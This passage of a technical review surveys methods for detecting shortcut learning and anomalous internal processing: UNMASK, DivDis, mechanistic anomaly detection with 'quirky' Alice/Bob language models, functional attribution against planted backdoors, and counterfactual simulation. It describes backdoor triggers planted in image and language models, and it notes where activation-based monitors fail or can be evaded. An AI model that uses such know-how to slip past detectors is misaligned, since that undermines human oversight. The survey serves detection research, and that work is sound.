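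*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the swap test for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

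A pattern in the data may still play no role in the classifier, so two checks follow. The first looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier gives the usual label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern passes. In the second check, a language model edits the pattern out of a text while trying to preserve the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. UNMASK then computes

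Δ*p* = *p*(usual label after the edit) − *p*(usual label before the edit).

If Δ*p* is clearly negative on average, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, from MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues studied. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times as high with that pattern as without it. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses it.

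On film reviews and similar texts, the check confirmed none of 13 patterns based on sentiment words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of what the classifier should recognise.

UNMASK tests whether a model uses a feature, and its main result is an average change in probability. The edited pairs could also show which individual answers change, but very few may change if the average shift is only a few percentage points.

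### Naming the sounds behind a class

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted shortcuts by selecting recordings instead of altering them. They trained one classifier to recognize applause from clips that also contained laughter, and another from clips without laughter. They did the same with dogs and clocks, birds and wind, cars and male speech, and liquids and female speech.

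The method silences short segments of a recording to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, and keeps only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class and keeps the concepts that at least three of the six models support.

The classifiers learned four of the five planted shortcuts, judging by a significant fall in performance when the extra sound was missing. The liquid classifier's average recall, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The method clearly identified three of the four: "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which someone would have to investigate by listening. The dog classifier had not learned its planted shortcut, a clock, and the method did not report one.

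The method also produced some odd results, such as "explosion" for applause. It describes how a model recognises a class, so it can't show whether the model would have recognised a particular clip of applause without the laughter. Bolaños and colleagues leave it to a person to decide which concepts are shortcuts.

### Disagreement among classifiers

All these methods examine one classifier at a time. Another approach makes use of underspecification. It trains several classifiers that fit the same data by different features and compares their answers. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis and explain it with cows on grass and camels on sand. A network has several "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Training rewards every head for classifying the labelled photographs correctly, and for being statistically independent of the others on unlabelled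 photographs from the new source. The quantity it minimises is

Σᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + *λ*₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*f*ᵢ; *f*ⱼ) + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

*L* is the error of head *f*ᵢ on the labelled photographs, and *R* penalizes a head for giving every new photograph the same label. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head and its exact opposite disagree on every photograph but use the same features. Their mutual information is as high as that of two heads that always agree.

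A person then labels the new photographs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. DivDis therefore chooses between models and does not evaluate individual predictions. On a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched in training, DivDis used 16 labels from the new source and reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks.

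Flagging every answer on which the heads disagree can miss the answers that are right only by coincidence. Suppose one head uses only the ground, the other uses only body shape, and every animal is clearly visible. On the 1,000 photographs from the new region, the heads disagree about the 100 cows on sand and the 100 camels on grass. Flagging these would catch all 200 of the ground head's errors but none of its 800 coincidentally right answers, because the shape head gives the same answer on those 800.

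Disagreement between the heads flags a coincidentally right answer only if the other head is wrong. Suppose instead that the shape head fails on 200 animals that are lying down or half hidden, and that these animals are equally common on both kinds of ground.

| Ground head | Shape head | Photographs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 640 | no |
| right | wrong | 160 | yes |
| wrong | right | 160 | yes |
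| wrong | wrong | 40 | no |

The flags now include 160 of the ground head's 800 coincidentally right answers, but if the shape head is in use, they include 160 of its sound answers instead. Labelling the flagged photographs doesn't show which head to trust either, because each head is right on half of them.

The choice of unlabelled data also matters. In the new region, 80% of animals stand on their usual ground, so even a perfect shape head and a ground head share 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for identical heads. Training that pushes the shared information towards zero could move the heads away from the intended pair. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a related method, D-BAT, which trains classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on out-of-distribution data. According to the paper, a bad choice of out-of-distribution data can add a new shortcut. For instance,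 if all the new photographs are hazy, a second classifier could copy the first on clear photographs and reverse its answers on hazy ones, without learning anything about body shape.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Many planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones. A red square or a hospital tag has a clear edge, stays in one place and appears with only one class. The blurred background had no clear edge, and most of the explanations in the 2022 study failed to reveal it. Finding a tag is therefore weak evidence that a method would also find a difference in scanner settings or a combination of several faint clues.

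Selecting natural examples makes a planted shortcut more realistic. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) chose real chest X-rays so that the beam entered from the front in every image of an enlarged heart and from the back in every normal one. They did not change the images or the diagnoses. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on X-rays with the same link between view and diagnosis, but only about 40% when the link was reversed. A network that used only the view would have scored close to zero, so this one probably also used signs of disease. The link was still perfect in training, which is rare in ordinary hospital data.

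Such mixtures make the reference answers less certain. The ideal maps in the 2022 study marked only the shortcut, but a spurious score above 0.85 doesn't show that a network ignores everything else, so a map that correctly marked both the tag and the bones would have lost points. A "normal" network had passed tests for only three shortcuts and might have relied on a fourth that nobody planted.

Counterfactual edits introduce another error because removing a feature can change other things, as when a language model deletes a negation and also changes the sentence's length or tone. In a check of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 kept the correct label, and in the other six the classifier may have been right to change its answer. UNMASK also usually removes co-occurring patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributed.

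## Experiments that look for unusual internal processing

Unlike swap tests and planted shortcuts, mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to name a suspect feature. The experimenter compares the internal processing behind a new answer with the processing on a trusted set, and flags the answer if the two look different. For example, suppose a network recognises the cows in a trusted set of photographs by their bodies. If the network answers "cow" for a new photograph through different internal activity, the answer may depend on the grass instead.

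### Normal and abnormal reasons

Paul Christiano described this approach in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model has worked out internally when people can't rely on its output.

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict pictures of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will replace it with a fake between two frames. Both predictions may be accurate, and the pictures are the same. Christiano proposes two steps:

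1. On inputs without any tampering, find the normal reason why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond.
2. On a new input with the same prediction, test whether that reason still explains it.

These experiments test whether the model processes an input unusually, whereas OOD detection tests whether the input itself is unusual. If a network processes a photograph of a cow in fog in its normal way, the test should accept the answer even though the fog is unfamiliar. An ordinary-looking photograph can also cause unusual processing.

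A model may have several normal reasons for the same output. In the simplest case Christiano considers, the reasons never overlap, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the trusted cases. The experimenter chooses a small number *ε* that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted data. A set of reasons *S* is then "plausibly good" if

Σₖ∈S *p*ₖ ≥ (1 − *ε*)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

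A new output is suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it. Here is an invented example for a network that answers "cow", with *ε* set to 1%.

| Reason for the answer | Share of trusted "cow" answers | Flagged on a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 90% | no |
| Head | 9.2% | no |
| Grass | 0.5% | yes |
| Tail | 0.3% | yes |

The other reasons still explain 99.5% of the trusted answers without grass, so a new answer that depends on grass is suspicious. Removing the head leaves only 90.8% explained, so every plausibly good set of reasons includes it. The tail is a legitimate but rare clue, and flagging it is a false alarm. If grass had accounted for 10% of the trusted answers, the method would have classed it as normal.

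### Epistemic classifiers

An earlier method also checks a new answer against the network's internal processing of known examples. The "epistemic classifier" in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* looks for training examples that resemble the new input at several layers of the network. Let *h*ᵢ(*x*) be the activations that input *x* produces at layer *i*. The support for *x* at that layer is the set of labels found among its neighbours:

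*S*ᵢ(*x*) = {label of *z* : *z* is a training example and *h*ᵢ(*z*) is near *h*ᵢ(*x*)}.

"Near" can mean within a fixed distance or among the *k* closest examples. The justification *J*(*x*) combines the supports from all the chosen layers, but it is empty if any layer has no neighbours. The classifier outputs "I know" if *J*(*x*) contains only the network's own answer, "I may know" if it also contains other classes, and "I don't know" if it doesn't contain the answer. For a photograph that the network labels "cow", the rules work like this:

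| Neighbours' labels at an early layer | Neighbours' labels at a late layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | I know |
| cow and camel | cow | I may know |
| camel | camel | I don't know |
| no neighbours | cow | I don't know |

The distance has to suit the data. If it is very small, almost no input has neighbours and the output is always "I don't know". If it is very large, every input has neighbours from all classes and the output is always "I may know".

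The researchers compared this method with a threshold on softmax confidence, using a network that classified 96% of handwritten digits correctly. On ordinary digits, the fixed-distance version returned "I know" for 59% and was right on 99.7% of those. The confidence threshold did about as well. When the researchers altered the digits to mislead the network, the confidence threshold still accepted 85% of them, although the network classified only 2.6% of those correctly. The epistemic classifier returned "I know" for almost none of the altered digits.

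The method also withheld "I know" from many correct answers. The network was right on 91% of the ordinary digits that lacked full support, so missing support was weak evidence of an error on ordinary digits. According to the paper, distances between early-layer activations often don't match similarity of meaning, and searching large layers for neighbours is slow.

The main weakness for detecting coincidentally right answers is that the neighbours are evidence only for the label, so a network that recognises cows by the ground under them could output "I know" for any cow on grass. The experiments didn't test this case.

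### Models that follow two rules

An anomaly detector is easier to test on a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning existing language models on questions with two possible answers. They trained the models to give the correct answer when the prompt named Alice and the answer from a fallible rule when it named Bob.

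In one task, the model judges whether an addition is correct, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. In another, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob's rule checks only whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". Other researchers had found that shortcut in real training data.

Bob's rule doesn't always give a wrong answer:

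| Statement | Correct answer | Answer by Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | true | false |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | false | true |
| 12 + 14 = 50 | false | false |

A model that uses Bob's rule on the last statement is right by coincidence. The experimenters know which rule each prompt calls for, so these models come close to providing the labels that error-detection benchmarks lack.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, because people can often check a model's answers only on easy questions. They tested it on the hardest quarter of both Alice's and Bob's questions. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the answer from the activations. They measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probe outputs for a new question and those for Alice's easy questions. The detector separated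 Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

The study also found that probes could often recover the correct answer when the model was following Bob's rule. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between an untruthful predictor and a truthful one. Such a probe can expose a wrong output by giving a different answer. But when Bob's rule happens to be right, an accurate probe agrees with the output, so comparing the two can't reveal that the model used the rule.

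### Detecting the rule when it gives the right answer

In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could identify Bob's questions just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using more names. Their language model learned to answer correctly for 16 names like Alice and to apply the fallible rule for 16 names like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, though not to the language model.

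The experiment used two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors were "online", meaning they evaluated each question in isolation. Others were "offline" and could use the whole batch of test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's.

The best offline detector used a score called quantum entropy, computed from the model's activations in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted questions vary equally in every direction.
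2. Find the directions in which the test questions now vary most.
3. Score each test question by a mixture of its overall distance from the trusted average and its distance along the direction of greatest variation.

Suppose the rescaled test questions vary much more from north to south than from east to west. A question three units north of the trusted average then scores higher than one three units east, although both are equally far from the average. This helps when many anomalous questions lie in the same direction, as Bob's probably do because they all require the same rule.

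Johnston and colleagues also computed the AUROC separately for questions on which Bob's rule gives the correct answer, the comparison most directly relevant to coincidentally right answers. For each model, the table includes the online detector that did best on those questions.

| Model and detector | Rule and truth agree | Rule and truth disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, offline | 0.926 | 0.964 |
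| Llama, offline | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| Mistral, online | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| Llama, online | 0.763 | 0.768 |

The detectors worked about as well when Bob's rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one, so their success didn't depend on the model making an error. But Johnston and colleagues divided the questions by their labels, without checking the model's answers. The models may have answered some questions wrongly even when Bob's rule gave the right answer, because the questions were hard and the models had not learned the rule perfectly.

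### Where the detectors failed

The averages combine very different results. EleutherAI ran both studies, and its earlier report on the Mistral experiments, *MAD research update*, breaks the offline results down by task. The detector separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly on six of the nine tasks, including addition and questions about the population of cities, but did less well on the other three.

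| Task | Rule and truth agree | Rule and truth disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.818 | 0.805 |
| Science questions | 0.539 | 0.881 |

On the science questions, the detector was barely better than guessing when the rule was right. The data may partly explain this. Johnston and colleagues found that the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so nearly every test question differed from the trusted set in an irrelevant way.

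The best method also varied by task. On the sentence task, the Mahalanobis distance between activations had an AUROC of only 0.565 on agreeing questions, while a detector based on attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if parts of the network behaved differently, reached 0.947. A user would need known examples of anomalous answers to find out which method works better on a given task. Combining activations with attribution estimates did not reliably help.

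Llama's lower average is partly due to three tasks on which it had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so the detector had little to find. The detector's overall offline AUROC on Llama, 0.791, equals the mean of the published results for ten tasks. Without those three tasks, the mean is 0.90. Llama did learn two behaviours for the population questions, but the detector's AUROC there was only 0.54.

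### Names or rules

In a comparison that used Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, adding names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. The detectors in the original experiment had therefore probably relied partly on the names.

In the new design, a detector can't succeed just by flagging unfamiliar names, since all the test names are unfamiliar. But a subtler version of the problem remains. To select a rule, the model has to classify each name as Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector may respond to that classification instead of to how the model then answers the question.

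The modular addition results suggest that this happens. Mistral barely learned to answer these questions differently for the two groups, yet the offline detector still separated the groups perfectly, so its high score there isn't good evidence that it detected a change of rule. The similar results for agreeing and disagreeing questions also fit this explanation, because the name is equally visible in both.

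Natural shortcuts, such as using the grass in a photograph to classify it, usually come without such a label. A stricter experiment would have the model switch rules because of the content of the question, and would include changes of name or wording that leave the rule the same. A detector of changed processing should respond only to the switch in rules.

### Functional attribution

Activations are not the only possible evidence of how a model reached its answer. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead test whether two answers depend on the same parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. If changing the parameters in a way that harms one answer also tends to harm the other, the two answers probably share some of their processing. The method has five steps:

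1. Record the network's answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network. Each copy comes from the previous one by a small training step on ordinary data, a pull back towards the original parameters, and some random noise.
3. For every copy, measure the loss on each input, treating the original network's answer as correct. The loss is low when the copy still gives that answer a high probability.
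4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted input's losses across the copies.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the new input if the score is low.

No true label is needed for the new input, because the method tests the answer that the network actually gave. Suppose four altered copies produce these losses:

| Copy | Trusted photograph of a cow | New photograph A | New photograph B |
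|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The losses for A rise and fall with those for the trusted photograph, with a correlation of 1. The losses for B have a correlation of 0 with those for the trusted photograph. If no other trusted photograph matches B better, the method flags B.

The simplest score averages the correlations over all *n* trusted inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₙ:

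score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ corr(*ℓ*(*x*), *ℓ*(*z*ᵢ)),

where *ℓ*(*x*) is the list of losses for input *x*. For images, Keenan and colleagues often did better by averaging within each class and keeping the highest average:

score(*x*) = max_c mean of corr(*ℓ*(*x*), *ℓ*(*z*)) over trusted inputs *z* in class *c*.

A normal photograph of a cow needs to resemble only the trusted cows, so its low correlation with camels should not count against it.

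### Why planted backdoors stand out

Keenan and colleagues explain the method in terms of directions in which the parameters can change. A small change in a "sharp" direction quickly worsens the answers on trusted inputs, while one in a "flat" direction hardly affects them. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, or someone would notice the fall in accuracy, so its processing should lie mostly in flat directions. Ordinary answers depend more on sharp directions, so the two kinds of loss should have little correlation.

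Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the directions exactly. For normal inputs, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's energy, a measure of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the parameters. For inputs with the backdoor's trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions. Their mathematical argument relies on an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for real networks, and they present it as intuition.

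The argument is weaker for natural shortcuts. If a network learned from thousands of ordinary photographs to rely on grass, the parameters that respond to grass affect many of its normal answers. Changing them would also harm performance on trusted photographs, so the shortcut would not lie mainly in flat directions.

### Results for functional attribution

The main tests used backdoors planted in image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues measured performance with the defence effectiveness rating:

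DER = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without rejecting normal images scores close to 1. When 5% of the training images contained a trigger, the best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. An offline version reached 0.97. When only 0.1% of the training images contained one, the online average fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best alternative. The researchers chose the most favourable threshold for each detection method, which a user without labelled attacks could not do.

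Functional attribution also worked on language models. In one test, a model gave a planted response whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best activation-based detector reached 0.76. People can evade activation-based detectors, so a method that uses different evidence could complement those detectors.

These backdoor tests don't measure coincidentally right answers. A network with a backdoor for "aeroplane" would correctly label a photograph of an aeroplane that contained the trigger, perhaps only because of the trigger. But the image benchmark added triggers only to images from other classes, so every successful attack produced a wrong answer.

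Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky addition model and perfectly separated Alice's statements from Bob's. They did not report separate results for statements on which the two rules agree, and the trusted and test statements were equally difficult. The prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, so the method may have detected the name.

Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on OOD inputs preliminary. For this test, they changed the method to track the network's full set of probabilities instead of the loss on its answer. The table shows the AUROC for images of new classes, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

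| Method | CIFAR-10, similar new classes | CIFAR-10, very different images | CIFAR-100, similar new classes | CIFAR-100, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

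The offline version did best on very different images but did worse than both simple methods on similar ones. The study has no comparable test on unfamiliar images of known classes, where coincidentally right answers occur.

The method is also slow. With 2,000 altered copies, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 seconds for one of the existing defences, though about 250 copies were enough in one image experiment. On a language model with about two billion parameters, it took 12 seconds per prompt, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using their method to check the inputs it flags.

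### What a trusted set has to contain

All these methods use trusted examples to define normal processing, so the classifier must get those examples right, and not just by coincidence. To test what happens when some examples don't meet this requirement, Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set and measured the AUROC of both scores.

| Share of trusted images with the trigger | Average over all trusted images | Highest class average |
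|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates realistic levels of contamination, which is reasonable for a rare backdoor. But a natural shortcut could be present in far more than 5% of the trusted set, for example if the set consists mostly of cows on grass.

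Labels can't solve this problem, because they can only be used to check the answers. To build a sound trusted set for the cow-and-camel network, someone would have to include cows on sand and camels on grass, or run swap tests on the candidates. Both options require already suspecting that the network relies on the ground, which removes some of the advantage of a method that doesn't need a suspected cue. The method could still be worthwhile if checking a few hundred trusted answers by hand allowed the detector to check thousands of new ones. The trusted set may not need to be large. In one of the backdoor experiments, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

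### What counts as a different mechanism

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a different mechanism. Two photographs of cows never produce exactly the same activations, and a network may recognise one cow mainly by its head and another mainly by its legs. Someone could call these two mechanisms or two instances of one, depending on how finely they divide the processing. In the experiments, the trigger or the name marks by design which inputs use a different mechanism, but natural images have no such marker.

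ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it did not yet have "an adequate notion of 'explanation'". In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed an attempt to formalise heuristic reasoning in mathematics, in the hope that it would define a mechanistic anomaly. Others have proceeded without such a definition, including Erik Jenner and collaborators, who favour building better detectors and progressively harder benchmarks to complement ARC's theoretical work.

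ARC also proposed test problems in which coincidences arise naturally. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid and passes two sensors 200 steps apart. In the training examples, whenever the sensors detect gliders with this timing, a single glider has passed both. The detector has to recognise a new case in which two separate gliders happen to arrive at the right moments. In another problem, a network trained to find squares may respond to four unrelated lines that happen to form one. ARC also suggested studying language models that give the same answer to two versions of a question, either because they recognise that the question is the same or by coincidence.

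The glider problem differs from a shortcut because the coincidence is in the events the model predicts, and the model may predict both sensors by sound reasoning. The language-model problem is closer to a coincidentally right answer, because the coincidence is in how the model produces its output.

### Harmless novelty

A sound answer can also involve unusual processing. ARC's example is a model trained only on situations where nobody tries to steal the diamond. If the model later plans a clever defence against a robber, the diamond really is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in training. A detector may flag this defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. A network that usually sees whole cows might correctly recognise a cow from its head alone, and a detector could flag that answer even though the network based it on the cow itself.

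EleutherAI plotted a quirky Mistral model's middle-layer activations on the population questions. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, but the second separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. A score that gave the second direction more weight would have flagged hard questions that the model was answering normally.

ARC considers such false alarms acceptable in some uses, for example when a person can review each flagged case. For other uses, it sketches a remedy: adding a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody tried to steal it or because the defence worked, that fact explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. A robber who takes the diamond has to tamper with each sensor. The detector would test whether the two readings agree for the normal reason, so it could accept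 a new kind of defence while still flagging the theft. ARC has put this idea aside until it has a workable account of what an explanation is.

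## Causal tests of internal mechanisms and stated reasons

Trusted-set detectors look for unusual processing without specifying what normal processing is, whereas causal abstraction starts from an explicit hypothesis. A researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be using, finds the parts of the network that seem to hold the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing those parts has the effects the algorithm predicts. If it does, the algorithm is a simplified description, or abstraction, of how the network computes its answers.

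### Locating an algorithm inside a network

The basic test is an interchange intervention, which replaces a value inside the network with the corresponding value from a run on another input. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare it to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If its output changes as expected, the variable controls the output.

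*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a language model decides whether an item's price falls within a range. The hypothesised algorithm separately checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" only if both are true.

Suppose the first run, called the base, asks whether a $12 item costs between $5 and $10. The second run, called the source, asks whether a $7 item costs between $3 and $9. Both checks are true in the source. The algorithm predicts the following answers when the experimenter copies one check from the source into the base:

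| Copied into the base | Above the lower limit | Below the upper limit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true | false | no |
| Upper-limit check | true | true | yes |
| Lower-limit check | true | false | no |

The last row matters as much as the second because if copying the supposed lower-limit check also changed the answer to "yes", the copied part would contain more than that check, perhaps the source's whole answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that give the predicted answer.

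A network has no labelled variables, and it may spread one check over many activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which directions in the activations to copy. If the columns of a matrix *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

For example, let the base state be (3, 1), the source state (5, 4), and the learned direction the diagonal along which both numbers rise equally. The intervention produces (5.5, 3.5), which has the source's sum, 9, and the base's difference, 2. DAS adjusts the directions until the interventions give the predicted answers as often as possible. Huang and colleagues studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and located the lower-limit check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check around layers 11 and 12, both at the position of the item's price.

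### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues then used the located variables to predict whether the model's answers to new questions were right. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Collect *k* familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
2. Run the model on the new question and copy the located variable from that run into the run for each familiar question.
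3. Work out what the algorithm predicts for each familiar question, using the value of the variable implied by the model's own answer to the new question.
4. Count how often the prediction comes true.

The score for a new question *x* is

score(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ 1[answer to *z*ᵢ after copying from *x* = predicted answer],

where *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the familiar questions and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new price question, which implies that both checks were true. The experimenter copies its upper-limit check into four questions about items that were too expensive. All four answers should change from "no" to "yes". If only three do, the score for that check is 0.75. A second version of the method uses the probability of the predicted answer instead of counting matches.

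The study covered four tasks besides price ranges: finding the name that occurs only once in a short story, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each of the five tasks had two OOD variants. The researchers defined a shift relative to the task's algorithm, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a language model was trained on. Each variant changed the wording or the values in the question but not the algorithm, and each lowered the model's accuracy.

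The baselines were the model's confidence, computed in several ways, and probes trained to predict from internal activations whether an answer is right. Test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for one variant of each task. For the baselines, it includes the best version of confidence and a probe on the last word of the prompt.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
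|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten variants. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, but do not say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Its advantage came from maintaining its performance under distribution shift. On price questions with the usual dollar sign, the probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, but changing the currency sign cut the probe's AUROC to 0.627.

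The method requires a good hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers could only represent how the model selects a lettered option. On the unaltered questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

*Inside-Out*, a related method for image classifiers, extracts the causal interactions between a vision transformer's internal representations (its "circuit") and uses them to predict how well the network will perform on unlabelled images. This helps choose or monitor a network but does not evaluate individual answers.

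### Right answers without the mechanism

Counterfactual simulation comes close to a test for coincidentally right answers, but Huang and colleagues graded it on how well it predicts whether the model's answer is right. If the model gets a price question right without making the two checks, the score should be low. They count that low score as a mistake by the detector because the answer is right, even though the score correctly flags a coincidentally right answer.

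This group can be large when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the model is always right when it uses the algorithm, and otherwise falls back on some other method that is right with probability *q*. If its overall accuracy is *a*, the share of all answers that are right without the algorithm is

(1 − *a*) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

Adding typing errors to the price questions lowered the model's accuracy to 80%. The table shows what this could mean for 100 answers.

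| Fallback method | Right, with the algorithm | Right, without it | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right a quarter of the time | 73 | 7 | 20 |
| Coin toss | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Right two thirds of the time | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If the model guesses by coin toss, lucky answers are as common as wrong ones and make up a quarter of the right answers. The last row is also plausible, because if the three prices in a question are drawn independently from the same range, the item falls outside the limits two thirds of the time, and a model that answers "no" whenever it is confused would be right that often. There would be fewer lucky answers if some errors came from the algorithm itself, for example because the model misread a price before checking it.

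These lucky answers also limit the AUROC for correctness that a perfect detector of the algorithm could reach. In the coin-toss case, it would give high scores to 60 of the 80 right answers and low scores to the other 20 and all the wrong answers, for an AUROC of only 0.875. A detector that also gave the lucky answers high scores would reach 1, so this evaluation has the same bias as the error-detection metrics for confidence.

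The design of one city variant rules out an obvious kind of coincidence. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, such as Suriname, and then asked about a city in another country, so a model that copied the country from the examples was always wrong. If some of the test cities had been in the same country as the examples, copying would have produced some right answers by coincidence, and the researchers could have checked whether those answers received low scores.

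Even among right answers, a low score would not prove coincidence. Huang and colleagues noticed that when the price fails the lower-limit check, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper limit. They call this a shortcut, but it is sound, because a price below the lower limit is outside the range whatever the upper limit is. A high score shows only that the copied variable can produce the predicted answer in other runs. The model may have computed that variable and still based its own answer on something else.

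### Verdicts on computer code

Campos and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether a computer program is correct. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each one. The researchers ran tests to find out which verdicts were right. They trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested the predictors on programs in another.

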